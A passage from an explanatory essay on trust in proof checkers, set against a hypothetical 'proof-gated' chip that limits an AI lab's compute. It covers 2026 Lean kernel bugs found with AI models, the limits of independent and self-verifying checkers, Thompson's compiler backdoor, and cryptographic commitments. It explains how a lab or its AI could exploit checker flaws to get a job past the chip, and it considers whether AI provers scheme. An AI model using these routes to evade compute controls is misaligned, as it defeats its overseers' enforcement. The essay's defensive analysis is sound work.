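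De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that people who rely on it need current versions of both checkers. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available. These explanations are about equally bad for a defender, because an attacker can either use public bug reports to target people who haven't updated or use a strong model to find bugs without the reports.

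Lean4lean didn't help either, because its code for this kind of definition was a port of the official kernel's code and had the same bug.

Some people proposed blocking the exploit before it reached the kernel. Lean's ordinary front end, which translates what users write into the kernel's language, would have caught the faulty definition. The exploit worked only because Lean also lets users write programs that send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura rejected restricting such programs, because an attacker could still bypass the front end by writing the proof file directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input by itself. The chip must do the same, since the lab controls all the software that produces the proofs it checks.

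### How much belongs in a kernel

Paulson drew a different lesson from the episode, blaming how much is built into Lean's kernel, including general rules for data types and recursive functions. Rocq's kernel has such rules too, and a number of its soundness bugs came from them. A kernel based on set theory, or on the simpler type theory behind HOL Light, starts from a few basic principles, and users construct recursion from them, which Paulson compares to breaking rocks. But a mistake in that work only makes a proof fail, whereas one in the kernel can make every false statement provable.

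Commenters on Hacker News noted that users of Lean and Rocq often want a proof to contain an algorithm that can run. The kernels of both systems therefore evaluate recursive functions and have to make sure that these functions terminate, while HOL Light's kernel does hardly any evaluation. One commenter thought the richer kernels were a pragmatic choice that had become outdated now that AI makes formal proofs quick to write.

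Paulson was also unimpressed by stored proofs. He compared them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere on a trailer, only to find, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. On July 30, he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Two days later, de Moura's postmortem supplied something close to one. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to search Lean's kernel and found six more bugs, all of which Nanoda caught. The release notes that Lean (2026) published on August 10 class three of the six as soundness problems and a fourth as a possible one. They also show that one of the three could have got past comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest, if comparator had relied on the official kernel alone. Comparator rechecks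 an exported copy of a proof, away from the code that produced it. This stops attacks that depend on tampering with the kernel while it runs, such as one that Patrick Hulin discovered in July with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that Lean (2026) fixed on July 22. It can't stop a false proof that exploits a flaw in the official kernel's own reasoning, but in this case Nanoda could.

A second checker does sometimes help, although the evidence comes from people looking for bugs, not from an attack that nanoda stopped. Paulson's point about size also holds. The chip could use both ideas by storing its proofs and using a very simple logic. Proving a limit on operations takes little more than arithmetic and a way to reason about loops, so the checker could omit most of the features where the bugs appeared. The proofs would be longer, but this would matter less because an AI would write them.

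### A flaw outside the kernel

In September the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is true, but the proof was nonsense, as *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains. The company came across the flaw behind the proof while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method.

This time the fault was outside Lean's kernel. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and some of its basic functions exist both as a mathematical definition, which the kernel uses, and as fast compiled code. For one text-handling function, the two gave different answers to an extreme input, so a proof that used both answers could derive a contradiction. Lean's developers merged a fix for the most dangerous part about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

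The kernel doesn't normally accept answers from compiled code. A user can ask it to, which saves time on heavy calculations, but Lean then records an extra axiom that the compiled answer is right. This axiom appeared when Trail of Bits printed the list of the proof's assumptions, so anyone who read the list would have known that the proof relied on the compiler as well as the kernel.

In the three-line example, the extra axiom corresponds to a statement that the lab has added to the checker's list. A checker that follows its rules perfectly will still derive false conclusions from a false statement on the list. The chip must therefore fix the list in advance and reject any proof that uses an axiom not on it. People may skip reading the axioms or forget to, but a machine can check them every time.

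Even with a fixed list, checking still depends on a compiler, because somebody has to compile the checker. A programmer on Hacker News recalled debugging a solver for logic puzzles that reported no solution to a problem that had one. The cause was a bug in gcc, one of the most widely used compilers.

### What a second checker is worth

The case for several checkers rests on multiplication. Suppose each of two checkers has a 5% chance of containing a bug that an attacker could exploit. If the bugs are independent, the chance that both checkers have one is

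0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%. A third such checker would bring it down to 0.0125%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a second checker looks like such a bargain.

The general formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where A and B are the events that the first and the second checker have an exploitable bug. Independence means that a bug in the first makes a bug in the second no more likely, so that the last term stays at 5%. For lean4lean and the official kernel it was plainly higher, because one had copied code from the other. If half of the first checker's bugs carry over to the second, the chance that both fail is 2.5%, ten times the advertised figure.

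Even a small shared risk matters. Suppose that 1 percentage point of each checker's 5% comes from a shared cause, such as an ambiguous description of the logic that both programmers misread in the same way. The chance that both fail is then about 1.2%. Adding more checkers hardly helps, because the shared flaw would affect all of them, so the chance that they all fail can't drop below 1%.

| Assumption about the two checkers | Chance that both are exploitable |
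|---|---|
| 5% each, independent | 0.25% |
| 5% each, including a shared 1% | About 1.2% |
| 5% each, half of one checker's bugs carry over | 2.5% |
| 50% each, independent | 25% |

The last row is there because 5% may be too generous. Lean's August release notes list five definite soundness bugs in the official kernel, including those that Hulin and Kumar exposed. Stérin's model found two in nanoda in the spring, and Chen reported another in July. Both checkers probably had exploitable bugs at the same time for much of 2026, so multiplying small probabilities would have given a badly misleading answer.

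An adversary can also weaken the protection by finding a single file that exploits bugs in both checkers, as Kumar's file did. If an honest prover makes mistakes at random, and one mistaken proof in a thousand slips past each checker independently, only about one in a million slips past both. But an adversary can search for a proof that does, and once it has one, that proof works every time. The notes for the July 28 release from Lean (2026) warn that, because of the nature of the kernel bug, an attacker could write a proof that exploited both it and an unrelated bug in another checker. A second checker therefore helps against accidents even when both are flawed, but it may help against an adversary only if at least one is sound or no single file can exploit the flaws in both.

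The adversary can also wait until both checkers are exploitable at once. Suppose updates give each checker an independent 5% chance of having an exploitable bug each month. Over four years, the chance that both are exploitable in at least one month is 1 − 0.9975⁴⁸, or about 11%. A chip that never updates avoids new bugs but keeps its old ones, and the Collatz file got past nanoda only because that copy was a week out of date. Updating quickly is also risky. After reading that Lean's tools now follow nanoda's changes daily, a Hacker News commenter expected AI models to attack the way the checker is distributed more often than they would find flaws in its logic.

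For these reasons, 0.25% is far too low an estimate for a determined attacker, but a second checker is still worth having. It forces the attacker to find two bugs and make them fit together. It also gives defenders an easy way to find bugs, because whenever two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one of them is faulty. A kernel is a small, fixed piece of code, so each fix leaves fewer bugs to find.

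### Thirty-six checkers

Lean's developers responded to the summer's bugs by encouraging more people to write checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs each checker on the same collection of proofs, some valid and some deliberately broken, including tests based on the Collatz exploit. By December it had 36 checkers, according to Breitner. In late November nanoda rejected all 97 proofs that a checker must reject and accepted 148 of the 150 it must accept. A perfect score on the broken proofs is reassuring about known kinds of mistake, but less so about kinds that nobody has thought to test.

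The 36 checkers are not all independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental modified version of nanoda, which may well inherit nanoda's bugs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a checker that is "Not a nanoda fork" and that its programmer wrote from scratch. Kiota therefore adds much more redundancy than sonanoda does.

Checkers that share no code still implement the same logic. If that logic were inconsistent, all of them could correctly accept a proof of False. Mathematicians have fairly good reason to think it is consistent. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows that a close relative of Lean's logic can be translated into ordinary set theory with some additional assumptions about very large infinite sets. The checkers also receive the same statement, and adding more kernels does not test whether it is the one its readers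 had in mind. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) reports that all six kernel checks on a public service accepted a valid proof of a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture.

Requiring several checkers to agree also has a drawback, because a checker can fail to accept a valid proof. Kiota failed to accept a long proof about the equations of fluid flow that nanoda checked in eight minutes. If the chip ran a job only when every checker accepted its proof, each additional checker would block some legitimate jobs. For a safety rule, that is probably less harmful than accepting a false proof.

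More recent work targets particular weaknesses that checkers share, as well as adding checkers. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, where the ordinary version might give a wrong answer. Two of the four additional kernels are nanoda and lean4lean. The third, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its checking algorithm is consistent, and the fourth, con-ron, is an AI translation of con-leche into Rust.

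Con-ron is a useful second checker even though it deliberately copies con-leche's algorithm. Con-leche's proof is meant to rule out mistakes in the algorithm, so any remaining bug is most likely in the compiler or the other software con-leche needs to run. Con-ron uses a different compiler and different supporting software, so the same bug is unlikely to exist in both. Two checkers can therefore safely share a design if there is separate evidence that the shared part is correct.

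These tools were soon used to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was more than 160 years old. Levent Alpöge published the proof in November, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted it, and con-leche was among the first that mathematicians turned to. Nobody has read the whole proof, so belief in it rests on the checkers and on a reading of the statement.

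The fear of scheming provers has so far not come true for Lean. Breitner has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, and he dismisses the apparent examples as publicity stunts. That is good evidence about AI systems doing mathematics, where they gain little from a false proof. But a lab whose jobs exceed the chip's limit would gain much more from one, and it could ask its AI to look for a bug.

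## Whether a checker can vouch for itself

The designers of the proof-gated chip would like a proof that their checker has no bugs for the lab's AI to exploit. Such a proof would be long and tedious, and people make mistakes in proofs like that, so the designers would want a machine to check it. A different checker may have bugs too, and a bug in the original checker could make it accept a false proof of its own correctness.

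Asking whether a checker can verify itself raises the regress of reliability again. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) uses Juvenal's question, in Latin, as a heading and then restates it as "Who checks the checker?"

A checker can go wrong because its program doesn't follow the rules of its logic, as happened with Lean's kernel in 2026. It can also go wrong because the rules themselves lead to a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logic able to express basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so proving that its rules are free of contradiction requires assumptions the logic itself can't prove.

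### Gödel's second theorem

Suppose T is a list of axioms that a computer could print out, and that T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A proof is a string of symbols, and one can code any string as a number. The claim that no proof from T ends in a contradiction is therefore a claim about numbers, which logicians write Con(T). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is:

if T is consistent, then T ⊬ Con(T)

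where ⊬ means "does not prove".

The argument uses a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof from T". If T proved G, it could also confirm that proof step by step, and so prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So a consistent T doesn't prove G. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within T, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T proved Con(T) as well, it would prove G, which a consistent T can't do.

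An inconsistent T proves every statement, including Con(T). Since only an inconsistent T can prove Con(T), a proof of Con(T) from T would show that T is inconsistent.

So anyone who wants to prove T consistent has to assume something that T can't prove. For example, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, because it proves that there is a set of numbers satisfying those axioms. ZFC can't prove its own consistency, but set theorists can prove it by adding an axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the operations ZFC provides. The sets below that size form a model of ZFC, so ZFC must be consistent. The enlarged system can't prove its own consistency either. Adding another inaccessible cardinal makes that proof possible, but the same question then arises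 about the system with two.

Each step assumes more than the one before, so none of these proofs would persuade someone who seriously doubted ZFC. Mathematicians trust ZFC mostly because nobody has found a contradiction in a century of use. That is good evidence, but Gottlob Frege's system for arithmetic also looked sound until Bertrand Russell sent him a contradiction in 1902. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, compares mathematicians to people in a penthouse who learn of a small fire lower down and, once the smoke has mostly cleared, carry on as if nothing were wrong.

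The chip doesn't need much of this, because its proofs use little more than arithmetic. A contradiction there would undermine most of mathematics as well as the chip's proofs.

### HOL Light checks HOL Light

HOL Light's kernel had about 400 lines of code in the language OCaml, and Harrison set out to verify it using HOL Light itself. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof in HOL, the system's logic, that HOL is consistent. Harrison proved two similar results instead:

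HOL + I ⊢ Con(HOL)

HOL ⊢ Con(HOL − ∞)

Here ∞ is HOL's axiom of infinity, which states that there are infinitely many objects, and I is an extra axiom that provides a much larger infinite set.

Without the axiom of infinity, every collection in HOL can be finite. The collections can start with two truth values and a single object. There are then 4 functions from truth values to truth values, 16 functions from those 4 to truth values, and so on. The collections grow quickly but never become infinite, so they all fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL has. With the axiom of infinity, the collections start at the size of the whole numbers and keep growing, and HOL can't prove that any set is large enough to hold them all. Axiom I states that such a set exists. Ordinary set theory proves this, so few mathematicians would object to Axiom I.

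Harrison's proof about HOL without the axiom of infinity was still useful, because almost all implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming variables, and such bugs produce a contradiction with or without the axiom. For example, the statement that for every x there is a y different from x lets a proof put any term in place of x. If the kernel puts in y without renaming the inner y, the result is that there is a y different from y. A correct kernel does this renaming first, and Harrison's proof covers the functions that do it.

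Strictly, the proof is about Harrison's HOL model of those functions, not about the OCaml code itself. The model left out the rules for introducing new definitions, which *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016) later covered. The model also left out some features of OCaml, including one that Harrison knew was a weakness. OCaml let programs change a piece of text after creating it, so the kernel's data was not fully protected.

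Another worry was that HOL Light had accepted the proof only because of a bug. Harrison replied that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere was unlikely to turn up in just this proof. HOL Light could also export the proof for checking in Isabelle, which has a similar logic but very different code. Harrison's argument is reasonable if whoever wrote the proof is honest. But a lab that wanted a faulty checker approved would look for such a bug, and only the check in Isabelle would be left to stop it.

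A related problem arises when one checker relies on another's verdicts, as a chip might after an update. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) wanted to infer that a statement is true from a proof that a copy of HOL can prove it. Even though the copy used the same logic, they needed an extra assumption about as strong as the existence of an inaccessible cardinal.

### Lean checks part of Lean

Lean's logic is stronger than HOL, so a proof of its consistency has to assume more. In a 2019 master's thesis, Mario Carneiro proved that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. *Lean4Lean* reports that one of the thesis's technical lemmas is wrong. The consistency result still holds because the thesis also describes a way to avoid the lemma. But Lean 4 has since changed the logic enough that the proof no longer applies directly.

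Carneiro (2021), in *Mathematics in the Computer*, distinguishes consistency from implementation correctness. A checker V is correct for a theory T if, for every statement φ,

V accepts some proof of φ from T ⇒ T ⊢ φ

V can be correct even if T is inconsistent, so Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from using V to prove that V is correct. Suppose V is correct and accepts a proof, from Peano arithmetic, that another checker W is correct. Then Peano arithmetic does prove that W is correct, so W is correct if Peano arithmetic proves only truths. But if W is V, this argument assumes that V is correct in order to conclude that V is correct.

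Carneiro points out that the argument is then circular, because it assumed from the start that V is correct. A checker that accepted every file would also accept a proof of its own correctness. A checker's approval of itself is therefore weak evidence if its designer may be dishonest. It helps more against honest mistakes, because people tend to find them while trying to write the proof. Carneiro's remedy is to keep the checker small and verify it independently in other systems.

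*Lean4Lean* gives an example from Lean's kernel, which stores a short summary with each expression so that it can quickly tell whether the expression contains certain variables. Carneiro tried to prove that the summary was always right and couldn't, because a deep enough expression overflowed the space for it. Lean then printed an error message and continued with the value zero, which meant "no variables here". An attacker could have used this to prove a contradiction by nesting one operation 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times, which few testers would have thought to try. Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash when the overflow occurs.

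In the 2021 slides, Carneiro asked whether Lean could prove Lean correct and answered "Nope, way too complicated". The first version of *Lean4Lean* reported only initial steps. The latest version has a proof for the main body of the checker, which works out the type of an expression and decides whether two expressions are equal by definition. The proof shows that any expression this part accepts obeys Lean's typing rules as Carneiro has formalised them.

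The proof assumes the definitions that Lean has already accepted. It doesn't yet cover the rules for data types or the code that adds new definitions, and nobody can use the kernel without that code. The verification had so far not covered the code with the bug behind July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

The proof also relies on some unproved conjectures about Lean's typing rules and on one false assumption, that the stored summary is right for every expression. Lean's definition gives the summary a maximum value, and some expressions need a larger one. In practice, the crash prevents anyone from reaching such an expression. But one can in principle prove anything from a false assumption, so for now the verification works as a very thorough code review and does not guarantee that the checker is correct.

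### Proofs about machine code

Harrison admitted that he had no fully satisfactory answer for a sceptic who doubts the compiler, the operating system or the hardware. The doubt is reasonable, because a kernel may have a few hundred lines but the software that runs it is much larger. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, put the source code of typical OCaml and Lisp systems at 15 to 50 megabytes.

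Davis and Myreen avoided most of this software by writing their own. Milawa is a theorem prover with a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp, and it runs on Jitawa, a small Lisp system they built for it. They used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows the logic and that Jitawa runs the kernel correctly. Together these results give one theorem, which says that when the kernel runs on Jitawa, it proves only statements that are true according to the semantics of Milawa's logic. The theorem covers 8,200 lines of machine code, but not a 200-line C program that sets aside memory before the verified code starts. It also assumes that HOL4 is right and that the processor behaves like a mathematical model of part of the x86 instruction set.

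In Milawa, one checker can also safely verify the next. As Milawa starts up, the kernel's simple proof checker checks a proof that a more powerful checker is sound, and the more powerful checker then takes over. Each new checker does the same for its successor, up to level 11. In Strulovici's chain of monitors, each monitor needed a larger reward than the last. Milawa's chain needs no such increase, because a valid proof of soundness gives the same assurance at level 11 as at level 2. The whole chain depends on the first checker, which Davis and Myreen verified from outside.

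In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) did similar work for a more widely used system, HOL Light. Candle is a clone of HOL Light, and they proved that every fact Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. They too worked in HOL4, so a bug in HOL4 could undermine both projects.

Theorems like these also depend on the description of the processor. *Taming an Authoritative Armv8 ISA Specification* (2022) points out that earlier proofs about code for Arm processors used unofficial descriptions of Arm's instructions and so are valid only if those descriptions match Arm's own.

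Candle's proof covers the program down to its machine code, but CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists a C compiler among the requirements for installing it.

### A backdoor that leaves no trace in the source

In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, used his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, to explain why that should worry people. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a processor runs. C compilers are often written in C, so people use the old version of a compiler to build the new one, and Thompson's attack exploits this practice.

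1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever the compiler translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
2. The attacker adds another change. Whenever the compiler translates its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, keeps the resulting machine code, and restores the original, innocent source.

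From then on, the source code of both the compiler and the password program is clean. But people build each new compiler with the corrupt one, which puts the backdoor back in. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write themselves.

The same trick would work against the chip. A corrupt compiler could add a few instructions to the proof checker so that it accepted any file containing a secret phrase. A proof that the checker's source is correct would still be true, but it would be useless against this attack. A proof about the machine code would be much better, because it would apply to the exact bytes that run, however they were produced. But HOL4 is itself compiled, so a corrupt compiler could have tampered with it.

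### Two compilers and one source

David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The test requires the suspect compiler, the source code it supposedly came from, and a second compiler written by somebody else.

The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler. The resulting program should behave as the source specifies, but it won't match the suspect compiler byte for byte, because different compilers translate the same source differently. The tester then uses this new program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is an accurate translation of its own source, the result should match it exactly, because two programs that behave identically have translated the same text.

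| Suspect compiler | Second compiler | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Files match |
| Has Thompson's backdoor | Honest | Files differ, which exposes the attack |
| Has Thompson's backdoor | Inserts the same backdoor | Files match, and the attack succeeds |
| Honest | Inserts a backdoor | Files differ, a false alarm about the suspect |

The test assumes that the second compiler has no backdoor that this particular source code triggers. The compiler doesn't otherwise have to be trustworthy, and may be slow, out of date, or even malicious in some unrelated way. The tester can also repeat the test with several compilers, and one without such a backdoor is enough to reveal a mismatch. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in advance, without knowing which ones a tester might pick.

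Compilation must also always give the same output for the same input. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source. Somebody still has to read the source, which for a major compiler runs to millions of lines.

### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to start without a compiler. A program called hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes out the bytes they represent. It is so simple that a person can check its machine code by hand against the processor's manual. Programmers use it to build a slightly more convenient tool, then use each tool to build a better one, until they have a simple C compiler and then a full one. Each stage consists of source code that people can read.

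In 2023 the developers of Guix, a system for building and distributing software, announced that they could build more than 22,000 packages from a seed of 357 bytes, the size of about 60 words of English text. They still needed an ordinary Linux system and some ready-made programs to manage the process, so they had to trust those as well as the seed.

The chip's designers could stop much earlier, because a checker of a few thousand lines, written in a simple enough language, needs only a small compiler from an early stage. A few careful readers could plausibly read all of the seed, the compiler and the checker, but they couldn't do the same with a modern C compiler.

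### Agreement and repetition

Davis and Myreen, building on a remark by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, divide trust in a program into two questions. The exact question is whether the program would do the right thing if the machine executed it correctly, and the inexact one is whether the physical machine does so. Proof can settle only the exact question, and only for people who accept the axioms. So the chain ends with axioms, a seed and a processor, which people accept because they have examined and used them for a long time without finding anything wrong.

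On one reading, the chain therefore ends in an agreement among people. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that all proof works like this. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because they read its proof, explain it to each other, use the result and fail to break it. They thought that people could never come to believe proofs about programs this way, because such proofs are so long and dull that nobody would read them.

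Granville regards proof as a "social compact" and worries that a proof assistant that only its own logic can check may keep repeating a subtle error. He suggests that different programs should check each other. People can also guard against faulty equipment by repeating a calculation on different chips with different software.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since tested the 1979 argument. Nobody has read the whole proof, but people have read, rewritten, attacked and repaired the checkers that accepted it, which is much the same process De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. They seem to have been right about how confidence grows, but wrong that it has to be built separately for each proof.

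On the other reading, nobody has to accept the agreement on faith. A sceptic can choose the axioms, type in the seed, build the compiler, compile the checker and run it on a processor from any shop. Few people have the skill or patience for all this, so most would rely on someone else who had done it. But they needn't rely on anyone in particular, and others can test a pair of mismatched files as easily as a false proof.

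The wife and the guards in Juvenal's satire could keep their secret because nobody else was in the room, but people who rig a compiler or a checker have to hope that nobody anywhere repeats the test with honest tools. For the guardian regress, this difference matters more than people's need to agree on a starting point.

But repetition helps only if everyone tests the same checker and the same rules. A manufacturer could show one version to a regulator and another to a customer.

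## What cryptographic commitments bind, and on what assumptions

A manufacturer can show a regulator and a customer different versions of a checker undetected as long as they never compare copies. If it must first publish the hash of the checker and the rules in a newspaper, the regulator and the customer can each check their own copy against that hash. Different versions will both pass only if the manufacturer can find two files with the same hash.

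The published hash is a simple commitment, a cryptographic message that fixes a value so that the sender can reveal it later but not change it. Most commitments also keep the value secret until then. In the commit phase, the sender combines a message m with a random number r and publishes the result, c. In the open phase, the sender reveals m and r, and anyone can redo the calculation and compare the answer with c. The scheme is hiding if the receiver can't learn anything useful about m from c. It is binding if the sender can't open the same c to a different message.

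### A sealed bid

In Hurwicz's auction, a bidder could pay the clerk to steam open a rival's envelope. The bidders could send hashes of their bids instead, but if bids are whole pounds up to a million, the clerk can hash all million numbers in about a second and see which one matches. So each bidder puts 256 random bits in front of the bid and hashes the whole string. The clerk would then have to guess the random bits too. After the deadline, the bidders reveal their bids and random bits, and everyone can check them against the hashes.

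A bidder who wants to change a bid needs to find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than 256-bit hashes, but the best general method of finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At 10²¹ attempts a second, roughly the speed of the Bitcoin network in 2025, that would take about 10 billion years.

A small design mistake can stop a commitment from binding, whatever assumptions it rests on. If the random string has no fixed length, a bidder who hashed "7315" can later claim a bid of either 15 or 315, by saying that the random part was 73 or 7. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) lists missing boundaries of this kind among the flaws that AI agents found in published cryptographic schemes. Eight schemes failed, including a commitment that its sender could open to any message. In all eight, the flaw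 was in the construction built on top of the hard problem that was supposed to protect the scheme.

### A commitment with small numbers

Torben Pedersen's scheme of 1991 hides its message perfectly. It uses modular arithmetic, in which one divides each result by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. Let that number be 23, and take g = 2 and h = 3. The powers of 2 run through 11 values before they repeat, so exponents matter only modulo 11. The commitment is

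c = gᵐhʳ mod 23

If m = 5 and r = 4, then 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, and 3⁴ = 81 leaves 12. Multiplying the remainders gives 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves 16, so the sender publishes 16.

The receiver learns nothing from this, because every message from 0 to 10 has exactly one r that gives 16. For example, m = 6 and r = 8 also work. But a sender who finds that second pair can open the commitment as 6.

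Finding it is easy for someone who knows the number x for which h = gˣ. Here x = 8, since 2⁸ = 256 leaves 3. Conversely, anyone who can open c both as (m, r) and as (m′, r′) can calculate

x = (m − m′) / (r′ − r) mod 11

With the two pairs above, this is −1/4, which is 8 modulo 11 because 4 × 8 = 32 is one less than a multiple of 11. So cheating is exactly as hard as finding x, the discrete logarithm problem. Finding x takes seconds when the modulus is 23. Nobody has published a practical way to do it on ordinary computers when the modulus has 3,072 bits, although a large enough quantum computer could do it with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994.

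Whoever chooses h must not know x. A dishonest designer could pick x first, compute h from it, and then reopen commitments indefinitely. Deriving h from the hash of a public phrase prevents this.

Multiplying two Pedersen commitments also gives a commitment to the sum of their messages. This could help a regulator check the lab that split a job of 4.2 trillion operations in two to stay under the chip's limit. If the lab had to publish a commitment to the size of each job, the regulator could multiply the commitments and ask the lab to open only the total.

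### Why one property needs a hard problem

No scheme can be both hiding and binding against people with unlimited computing power. Suppose someone commits to "no". Such a receiver can try every r and list the messages that could have produced c. If "yes" isn't on the list, the receiver learns that the message wasn't "yes", so the scheme isn't hiding. If "yes" is on the list, some r opens c as "yes", and such a sender can find it, so the scheme isn't binding. This remains impossible even if each side is allowed a tiny chance of success.

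At least one property must therefore rest on a problem being too hard to solve, though designers can choose which property. Suppose the sender of a Pedersen commitment also publishes gʳ. That number determines r, and then c determines m, so nobody can open the commitment to any other message. But a receiver who can compute discrete logarithms can now read the message.

| Scheme | Hiding depends on | Binding depends on |
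|---|---|---|
| Hash of random bits and message | The hash function | The hash function |
| Pedersen | Only the randomness of r | Discrete logarithms being hard |
| Pedersen, with gʳ published | Discrete logarithms being hard | Nothing unproved |

The choice matters most for commitments that have to last. With the gʳ version, a receiver can store c for 30 years and read the message once somebody solves the hard problem, so a lab with long-lived secrets would prefer Pedersen's original scheme. In that scheme, a sender can cheat only by solving the problem before opening the commitment. A regulator who expects to open records decades later would prefer the version with gʳ, because the sender would have all that time to solve it.

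### Proving that a computation happened

A developer may never want to open a commitment to a valuable neural network. A succinct proof lets the developer show facts about the network while keeping it secret. The proof is a short string, sometimes only about 200 bytes, that shows a computation gave a certain result. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation.

The main idea is to replace many comparisons with one random test. Suppose a lab claims that two lists of a million numbers are identical. A checker can treat each list as the coefficients of a polynomial and compare the two polynomials' values at a point picked at random from 10⁷⁶ possibilities. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than a million points, so the chance that different lists pass is less than one in 10⁷⁰.

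To prove that a whole computation is correct, the lab records every intermediate result and encodes the record in polynomials so that two particular polynomials are identical exactly when every step is right. The lab commits to the polynomials before the checker chooses a point, then reveals their values at that point with a short proof that the values fit the commitment. The commitment must be binding, because a lab that could change the polynomials after learning the point could make polynomials that encode a wrong computation agree there.

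Firsov and Livshits, in *The Ouroboros of ZK*, define soundness for such proofs to mean that a cheating prover can't convince an honest verifier of something false, except with some small probability. In most succinct systems, soundness also depends on the prover being unable to solve certain hard problems. If the checker works, a formal proof that a program stays within its limit has no such chance of error and doesn't depend on any problem being hard. It also covers every input, whereas a succinct proof usually covers a single run.

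A developer could commit to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and let a regulator test that model. Later, the developer could accompany an output with a succinct proof that the committed model produced it from a given input. A customer could then tell if the developer had switched to a cheaper model after the tests. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so it would suit occasional checks better than every reply.

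### Records and deeds

Such a proof shows that the model in use is the one the regulator approved, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. If the regulator tested the model only in English and it gives dangerous medical advice in Welsh, the proof will still be valid.

A commitment keeps its sender from changing a record later, but it doesn't show that the record matches what the sender did. Suppose the polluting factory has to commit to its sensor readings every hour. It can't lower Tuesday's figure on Friday, but it can put the sensor in clean air or build a second chimney. Similarly, a lab can run a job on an undeclared machine and never make a commitment about it. The mathematics also can't prevent a sender from refusing to open a commitment, so somebody has to impose a penalty, or a smart contract has to hold a deposit that the sender loses by refusing.

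The proof-gated chip controls which jobs run, because its circuit won't load a job without a valid proof. The chip can use commitments to identify which rules and program a proof is about, but the circuit has to do the blocking.

### Secrets that somebody must destroy

Some succinct proofs depend on public numbers computed from a secret, s. Anyone who knows s in effect knows in advance which point the checker will test, and can forge a proof of anything. If one person created s, everyone else would have to trust that person to destroy it, so the chain of enforcement would again end with a human.

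A trusted set-up can divide this job among many people. With the small numbers from before, the first participant picks 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. The second picks 5 and raises 8 to that power, which leaves 16. The third picks 7 and raises 16 to that power, which leaves 18. The combined secret is 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, or 6 modulo 11, and indeed 2⁶ leaves 18. With realistic numbers, nobody could find the combined secret without all three parts or a solution to the discrete logarithm problem. (A real set-up publishes many such numbers, and participants prove that they did their step correctly.)

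One honest participant among n is therefore enough, as long as that person destroys their part, whereas in Strulovici's model even an endless line of monitors could fail. A sceptic can take part, and then doesn't need to trust anyone else to have destroyed theirs. Ethereum, a large blockchain, ran a set-up in 2023 with more than 140,000 contributions.

But honest participants can't correct a mistake in the instructions. Zcash is a digital currency that uses succinct proofs to hide payments while showing that nobody has created money from nothing. Six people carried out its first set-up in 2016. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, noticed a mistake in the set-up procedure, which the company had taken from a research paper. Participants had to publish numbers that provers didn't need, and a forger could use them to get around one of the checks and counterfeit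 unlimited coins. The company fixed the flaw that October and disclosed it in February 2019. It found no evidence of counterfeiting, although the privacy of the payments made it hard to be certain. The paper had been available to experts for years, but almost everyone had missed the error.

### Replacing the checker's random choice

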